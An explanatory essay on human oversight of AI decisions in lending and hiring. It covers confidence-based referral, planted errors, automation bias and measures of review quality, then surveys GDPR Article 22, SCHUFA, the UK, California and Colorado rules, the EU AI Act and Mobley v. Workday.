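| Model's confidence | Cases | Model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8,500 | 85 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 1,500 | 315 | 21% |

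If officers decide the 1,500 uncertain cases and get 15% of them wrong, they make 225 errors where the model would have made 315. Total errors fall from 400 to 310. In the earlier override example, officers who reviewed all 10,000 cases raised the total to 472.

Referral also gives officers more time for each file they review. Reviewing 10,000 files at 90 seconds each takes 250 hours. In that time, officers could instead spend ten minutes on each of the 1,500 referred files, enough to phone the applicant.

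This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the bank picked 1,500 cases at random, the model would get only about 60 of them wrong, and officers would help only if they erred on fewer than 4%. Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in how well their confidence predicts their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same level of reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A bank choosing a model should therefore test both its accuracy and how well its confidence predicts its errors.

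Officers must also beat the model on the cases they receive, where the model errs 21% of the time. If they got 25% wrong, they would make 375 errors and the total would rise to 460. This could happen because cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. In the American car-loan experiment, underwriters did worst on complex loans. An officer who can ask for new evidence is more likely to beat the model than one who rereads the same data.

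*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can refer the right cases only if it can predict where the person would do better, which it can't fully do when the person relies on information the system doesn't have. In the decorator's case, the model has no data indicating that a phone call would turn up signed contracts, so it wouldn't refer the case for that reason. The bank could partly solve this by letting applicants ask for an officer before the decision, although people with weak cases would ask too.

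An officer never sees the 85 errors among the confident cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food-aid payments in the United States, illustrates the value of also checking some of these cases. When the simulated AI was worse at detecting errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, and 25 met it by also running ordinary checks on unflagged cases.

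The bank could check 500 of the cases its model is confident about. At an error rate of 1%, the sample would contain about five errors, so the check wouldn't correct much. But if a distribution shift had pushed the rate up to 4%, there would be about 20, which should alert the people who run the model. Sweden's breast-screening trial was more cautious, since a radiologist still read every image that the AI rated low-risk.

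### Changing what reviewers see

Officers who do see a recommendation could record their own judgment first. The Spanish experiment with witness statements showed that this protects people from wrong advice but can also keep them from benefiting from correct advice. Recording a judgment first doesn't stop people from changing their minds afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave an estimate, then saw an AI's estimate and, on average, moved about halfway towards it. They relied on the AI more under time pressure.

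Seeing advice early can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. A loan officer who doesn't know whether to approve a loan, for example, should ask for another document. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy made them more likely to override the advice and improved their answers, but they still declined to answer much less often than people without advice.

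Recording a judgment before seeing the model's answer takes extra time, and an officer in a hurry can enter a token answer and then copy the model's. The main advantage may be the record, which shows the bank how often officers' first answers differed from the model's and which officers then changed theirs.

Another approach is to show less of the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each decided 50 real past applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned a bonus for every correct decision. A model had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. The specialists' accuracy was roughly as follows:

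| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's full estimate, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70 | 67% |

The specialists did best when they saw only whether the model's estimate was above or below a cut-off, provided the cut-off was right. Wrongly approving and wrongly refusing counted as equally bad here, so someone relying only on the model should approve anyone above 50. A cautious specialist who sees an estimate of 58 may still refuse. If the screen shows only "above 50", the specialist can't tell a 58 from a 95 and is more likely to approve. Specialists also decided about 7% faster this way than with the full estimate. Whether they saw the model's output before or after the application made no systematic difference.

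The model alone would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists had no information that the model lacked, so they could improve only by agreeing with it more often when it was right. Coarsening therefore makes sense where the law or the bank's policy requires a person to decide, but this experiment gives no reason to add a person where neither does. Coarsening could even do harm where officers have soft information. An officer who has seen the decorator's contracts needs to know whether the model's estimate was 49 or 5, because the contracts might outweigh one estimate but not the other.

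In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) found that people using one algorithm's recommendations made better hiring decisions than either unaided people or the best algorithm alone. Participants made 25 decisions about invented applicants, with recommendations from one of several algorithms. They did best with an algorithm designed to help when they were unsure, on the assumption that they would follow it only then. The task was simulated, and a company would need data on how its own recruiters respond to recommendations before it could build something similar.

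Lenders can also show officers the main reasons behind a recommendation, which helped loan evaluators choose better which cases to dispute.

### Making review a job people can do

Good information won't help officers who have stopped looking at it. A bank can test whether officers are still looking by inserting *planted errors*, files with a known mistake in the recommendation, and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. This also makes errors more common, which should make them easier to notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including such cases in training.

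Each planted file takes staff time, and the bank has to make sure none of them affects a real applicant. Old files with known outcomes are safer than altered live ones. Officers may learn to spot the planted kind of error, such as an impossible income, but still miss subtler ones. If they expect a mistake in every tenth file, they may also start overriding good recommendations.

The same book argues that people who work under speed targets should be able to override the AI without harming their careers. Targets like UnitedHealth's discourage overrides in a similar way. More time per case can relieve some of the pressure that made the pathologists rely on AI, but it is expensive unless the bank also refers fewer cases. It may also help little when the file lacks the fact that would expose the error.

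*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors at a German university who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive, and one described it as "like a chore". They also didn't know whether their comments changed anything.

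In week nine the researchers made six changes. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once. This made the purpose of the work clearer, but the tutors remained unsure about their impact.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One tutor noticed having treated the same thing as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. Better software can show tutors where they disagree, but somebody still has to decide how the assistant should behave. A bank leaves its officers in the same position if it tells them to "use judgment" without explaining what counts as a good reason to depart from the model.

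Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether the tutors caught more errors, and people's satisfaction with a tool is a poor guide to that. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

The tutors' uncertainty suggests another use for logs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a set of questions for employers, including whether they record overrides and use them to update the system. If officers keep overriding refusals of people with a temporary drop in income, the bank can check how those loans performed, change the model, and tell the officers that it did. Someone has to do this analysis, and training the model on unchecked overrides could reproduce the officers' prejudices. Asking for written reasons only for overrides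 could discourage them, so the bank could also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

### Appeals after an automated decision

The cheapest arrangement is to automate every decision and have people hear appeals. An applicant may bring new evidence, and the officer can spend an hour on the case. But suppose 200 of the model's 400 errors are wrongful refusals. If 5% of those applicants appeal, the share Cigna expected for one test, and all of them win, the officer corrects ten errors. The other 190 applicants go without a loan. Nobody appeals against a wrongful approval before the borrower becomes unable to pay.

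Appeals therefore work better as an addition to referral and audits than as a replacement for them.

### Measuring whether review is real

An organisation can have trained reviewers, a written procedure and an override button without correcting any errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists of such features with tests of whether reviewers actually detect and correct wrong outputs. Five measures help with the testing, but each can mislead:

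| Measure | Warning sign | Why a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Almost no overrides, although the model makes errors | Officers may be overriding the wrong cases |
| Share of planted errors caught | Low, or falling over time | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Accuracy of overrides | Fewer than half are right | It leaves out errors that nobody noticed |
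| Time per case | Too short to read the file | A file can be open without anyone reading it |
| Appeal reversals | Many appeals succeed | Most people with good grounds may never appeal |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI-written software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't reviewing. But similar rates don't show that the review is good. In the earlier example, officers overrode 3.1% of outputs from a model that erred on 4%, yet they added errors overall.

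Fewer than half of the overrides were right, so measuring their accuracy would have exposed the problem. A lender can measure this only for applicants officers approved against the model's advice, unless it also lends to a sample of those they refused.

A bank can plant errors to see what its officers miss, but it needs many of them to judge one officer. An officer who catches 12 out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If ten officers catch 120 out of 200, the range for the group narrows to 53–67%. Repeating the test each year would also show whether officers are losing their skills.

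None of the five measures shows whether officers and the model decide better together than either does alone. To find out, the bank could have officers decide a random share of cases without seeing the model's output, then compare these unaided decisions with the model's and the joint decisions. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks organisations to document target accuracy rates, acceptable tolerances and sampling methods. Setting these in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result.

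Appeals also need a comparison group. Suppose a bank refuses 4,000 people, 200 appeal and 80 win. That shows the bank wrongly refused at least 80 people, but reveals little about the 3,800 who didn't appeal. If officers reopen a random 200 of those 3,800 cases and find that six were wrongly refused, the bank can estimate that it wrongly refused about 114 of the people who didn't appeal.

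## What does the law require, and what counts as a real human decision?

Suppose an AI ranks job applicants for a large company and marks each one "advance" or "reject". A recruiter can change any mark, but she has to clear 200 an hour, which leaves 18 seconds per applicant. She rarely opens a CV, and she agrees with the AI 99 times in 100. Whether the law treats these as her decisions depends on where she works and on what the rule is meant to do. The main types of rule are:

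- *Limits on automation.* A company may let software decide alone only under certain conditions. The best-known example is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.
- *Duties to oversee the system.* Companies that build or use the software must make sure that suitable people can watch over it and step in. The EU's AI Act takes this approach.
- *Human review on request.* Software may decide, but the person affected can ask somebody to look again. The UK and Colorado rely largely on this.
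- *Decisions reserved for a professional.* Several American states do this for insurers' refusals of medical care. None of the laws below does it for hiring or lending.

### When has software decided alone?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application normally qualifies. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

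A lot therefore depends on the word "solely". In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a human click is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Lawyers call this *meaningful human involvement*, which means that a person must actually influence the decision rather than just sign it.

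The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score and got only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

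Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as one that can apply even where the bank's employee has real power to decide otherwise, because the test is whether the score was decisive in practice. The court didn't say exactly how much reliance is too much, but in the SCHUFA case a low score led to a refusal almost every time. An officer who sees the decorator's 9%, phones to ask about last year and checks the contracts is relying on the score much less. The ruling was about credit scores, but its reasoning seems to cover a company that sells CV rankings to employers too.

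The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies can now make such decisions in most cases without relying on one of the three exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Companies must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and get a person to intervene.

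The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, though ministers can make regulations about it. The ICO, the UK regulator, says in its guidance that human involvement should be active rather than a token gesture. Reviewers should weigh the recommendation, look at the input data, consider other relevant factors and be able to overrule the system.

California's privacy agency has written a more precise test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which companies must follow from January 2027, cover significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that the company uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

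1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition is the hardest to meet because it concerns what the reviewer actually does. A right to override the AI satisfies only the third. But the rules don't apply to a company that meets all three, even if the AI heavily influences its reviewers' decisions. Earlier drafts also covered software that was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped that part in 2025 after businesses objected.

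### Plans to change Article 22

The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the new wording would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

National governments have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it kept a change to the contract exception that would let a company treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

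Regulators currently read "necessary" narrowly, so the decorator's bank may struggle to explain why it needs full automation if it has plenty of loan officers. Under the June wording, having loan officers available would no longer count against it.

Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that the draft lacked support and governments didn't adopt it. The governments agreed on a position on 21 October. Four days later, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the European Parliament still had no position, and the two sides can't negotiate until it has one. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

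### Overseeing the system as a whole

The AI Act works more like product safety law. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding university admissions. Article 14 requires the *provider*, usually the company that builds the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, such as an employer or bank that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

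These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*.

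The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explained in its recitals that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. It also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. An employer using a high-risk system will still need trained overseers once Article 26 applies.

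Meeting these duties doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that even if an employer buys a well-designed system, trains its recruiters and warns them about automation bias, the system's ranking could still be decisive in practice. Article 22 would then apply.

### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware?

Article 14 also includes a duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the AI Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, but doubt the duty will be easy to enforce.

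Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator can't observe it directly. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing isn't effective. If they are right, evidence that reviewers deferred too much would count against the provider, which could face a large fine.

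That evidence would be hard to get. One wrongly rejected applicant proves very little, since careful recruiters also make mistakes. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, which would be slow and expensive to repeat for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who review the working conditions. An expert could check the time stamps on decisions, for example, and a new decision every 18 seconds would be hard to reconcile with careful review.

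Often it isn't clear which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider says its hiring software should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the target. But with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the recruiter may reasonably think the shortlist is fair. The provider's threshold also doesn't bind the recruiter, who is supposed to protect applicants' rights under discrimination law. If the recruiter accepts the shortlist, a court can't easily tell whether that was bias or judgment.

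The duty also falls on the provider, although the employer sets the target of 200 an hour. Article 26, which covers employers, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the two articles together and hold employers responsible for the causes they control. Their reading is plausible, but employers can't be sure of it until a court agrees.

They also notice a side effect of naming only one bias. A provider worried about fines could design its software to encourage doubt, and reviewers might then reject good recommendations, which would harm both the applicants and the employer.

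They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. The standards could include a checklist of known causes of both, or require tests of each oversight arrangement. A checklist would be cheaper but would provide much weaker evidence that the oversight works.

Laux and Ruschemeier see another gap. Providers can decide for themselves that a listed system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment, and the Article 14 duties then don't apply. But automation bias is most worrying in those supporting tools. The gap is smaller than it sounds for hiring and lending, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and software that scores individual applicants normally does.

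### Review after a rejection

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law covers software that materially influences an important decision, so a company can't avoid it by having a person make the final choice. After an unfavourable decision, the company must explain the software's role. The person affected can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for meaningful human review.

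Staney reported that Colorado's rules presume a score influenced the decision if the employer saw it. The employer then has to show that the score made no difference, which would be very difficult if the recruiter had it on her screen. This reverses the incentive in California, where a company can escape the rules by showing that a person was properly involved. Employers that want to avoid Colorado's law could hide the scores until recruiters have decided, which would also reduce anchoring.

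Most rejected applicants won't ask for a review, just as most people don't appeal other decisions. A company with 50,000 applicants may also have a good excuse to refuse one, since it can argue that a review isn't "commercially reasonable."

### Discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

Under American discrimination law, an employer can be liable if its selection process puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough business reason, whether a manager, a test or an algorithm produced the result. Whether the software company can also be liable has been an open question.

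Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems. All of them rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions.

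In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, let much of the case continue. Employers had allegedly let Workday reject some candidates and recommend others, work that employers traditionally do themselves. That could make Workday the employers' agent, and agents can be liable under federal discrimination law. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants over 40 could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring this kind of claim.

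These rulings show that having a person make the final decision may not protect a software company if its tools have already removed most of the candidates. None of them decided whether the tools discriminate. The court in SCHUFA reached a similar conclusion under an unrelated law.

An employer can't safely rely on its recruiters either. In the CV-screening experiment described earlier, reviewers largely reproduced the AI's racial bias. If that happened at a real company, the recruiters' approval wouldn't make the rejections lawful.

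### Two hundred rankings an hour

The table below shows how each of these rules would probably apply to the recruiter, assuming that she sees only the ranking and a short summary for most applicants.

| Rule | Does her review count? | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, since she doesn't consider the relevant data and the ranking is decisive | Find an exception, and offer human intervention |
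| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not, because her involvement is a token gesture | Tell applicants and let them contest the decision |
| California, from January 2027 | No, because she doesn't analyse other relevant information | Give notice beforehand, and often offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | It makes little difference, because she saw the ranking | Explain rejections and offer review where reasonable |
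| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The Act doesn't ask this, but her workload suggests that she lacks support | Give her the time, training and authority to oversee the system |
| US discrimination law | It is no defence in itself | Avoid unlawful discrimination, whoever decides |

Speed alone doesn't determine whether a recruiter made a real decision. If 150 of the 200 applicants lack a nursing licence that the job legally requires, she can check that in a few seconds each and be right every time, which leaves more than a minute for each of the other 50. A regulator would also want to know what information she could see, how often she opened a CV and whether she ever disagreed with the AI because of something its assessment left out.

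A ranking can also settle cases she never reaches. If she works from the top and stops once she has 20 good candidates, she hasn't decided anything about the person in 400th place. The software has in effect rejected that person, even if she spends half an hour on each of the top 20.

A review thorough enough to count as a human decision would take much more staff time. Reviewing 600 applications takes three hours at 200 an hour, but 50 hours at five minutes each. The employer might do better to admit that the first stage is automated. Under the European authorities' guidelines, automation may be necessary to produce a shortlist when a company receives tens of thousands of applications. The employer would then owe applicants the safeguards in Article 22, including a person to hear their objections, which would protect them better than having a hurried recruiter sign their rejections.

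### Green's case against relying on oversight

All of these tests assume that a reviewer with enough authority, information and time will catch the system's mistakes. Green thinks lawmakers have no good basis for this assumption. He divides the policies he surveyed into those that restrict solely automated decisions, those that require human discretion, and those that require meaningful human input. In his view, all three fail because, according to the evidence, people can't reliably do what the policies require.

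He also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. One of his examples is Eric Loomis, whose judge in Wisconsin had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, as long as the score wasn't the deciding factor and came with written warnings about its limits. The court relied on judges to discount the score appropriately, without evidence that warnings help them do that. This reliance on human judgment made it easier to accept a program that nobody in the courtroom could examine.

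Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all, and show with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. If nobody had tested that kind of oversight, the agency would have to test it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could refuse permission.

Testing human oversight where a system is used would deal with many of the problems in the AI Act. For hiring, credit and education tools, the provider generally assesses its own system before selling it, and can't know whether a particular employer will give recruiters 18 seconds or ten minutes for each decision. A test at the employer, with planted errors and the real workload, would show which errors the recruiters catch.

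But the proposal is harder to apply to companies. Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters, while a bank's customers have no similar say over its software. A regulator could approve oversight arrangements instead, but it would need staff to examine thousands of them. One test before launch wouldn't be enough either, because models change and so do reviewers' skills.

A strict standard could also leave a worse process in place. If reviewers fail the test, the agency may go back to having people decide alone, a process nobody would have tested. Most of the bail judges in the American city did worse than a simple algorithm would have done. A fair test would compare the reviewed system with whatever the agency would otherwise use, and Green's requirement would work best if agencies had to measure that alternative too.

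Green's claim about the evidence is also too sweeping if he means that oversight never works. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline caught many dangerously low scores, and an agency with similar results could present them as evidence under Green's own proposal.

### Explanation and challenge

Defenders of the existing rules can reply that the rules were meant to do more than catch errors. Article 22 also gives people a way to find out what happened and to object. Those rights are worth having even if human reviewers are no more accurate than the software.

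In Austria, an automated credit check led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had assessed her. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people in her position are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving her a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the details are trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against her rights.

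An explanation like that would help the decorator more than a loan officer's signature would, because the decorator could respond by sending the signed contracts or correcting a mistyped income.

This is a good reply to the charge that oversight rules achieve nothing, but it exposes a flaw in how lawmakers have written them. The strongest rights under Article 22 and its UK replacement apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, so an employer that adds a reviewer can argue that applicants have lost those rights. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is almost impossible to prove from outside whether a person really made a decision. A rejected applicant could therefore have trouble showing that the recruiter spent only 18 seconds on the file.

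Lawmakers could avoid this by giving people the same rights whenever a score influences a decision, whatever the reviewer did. Colorado's law partly does this. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, even if an employee made the decision. But someone who learns from the explanation that the AI misread their CV would need another law to make the employer reconsider.
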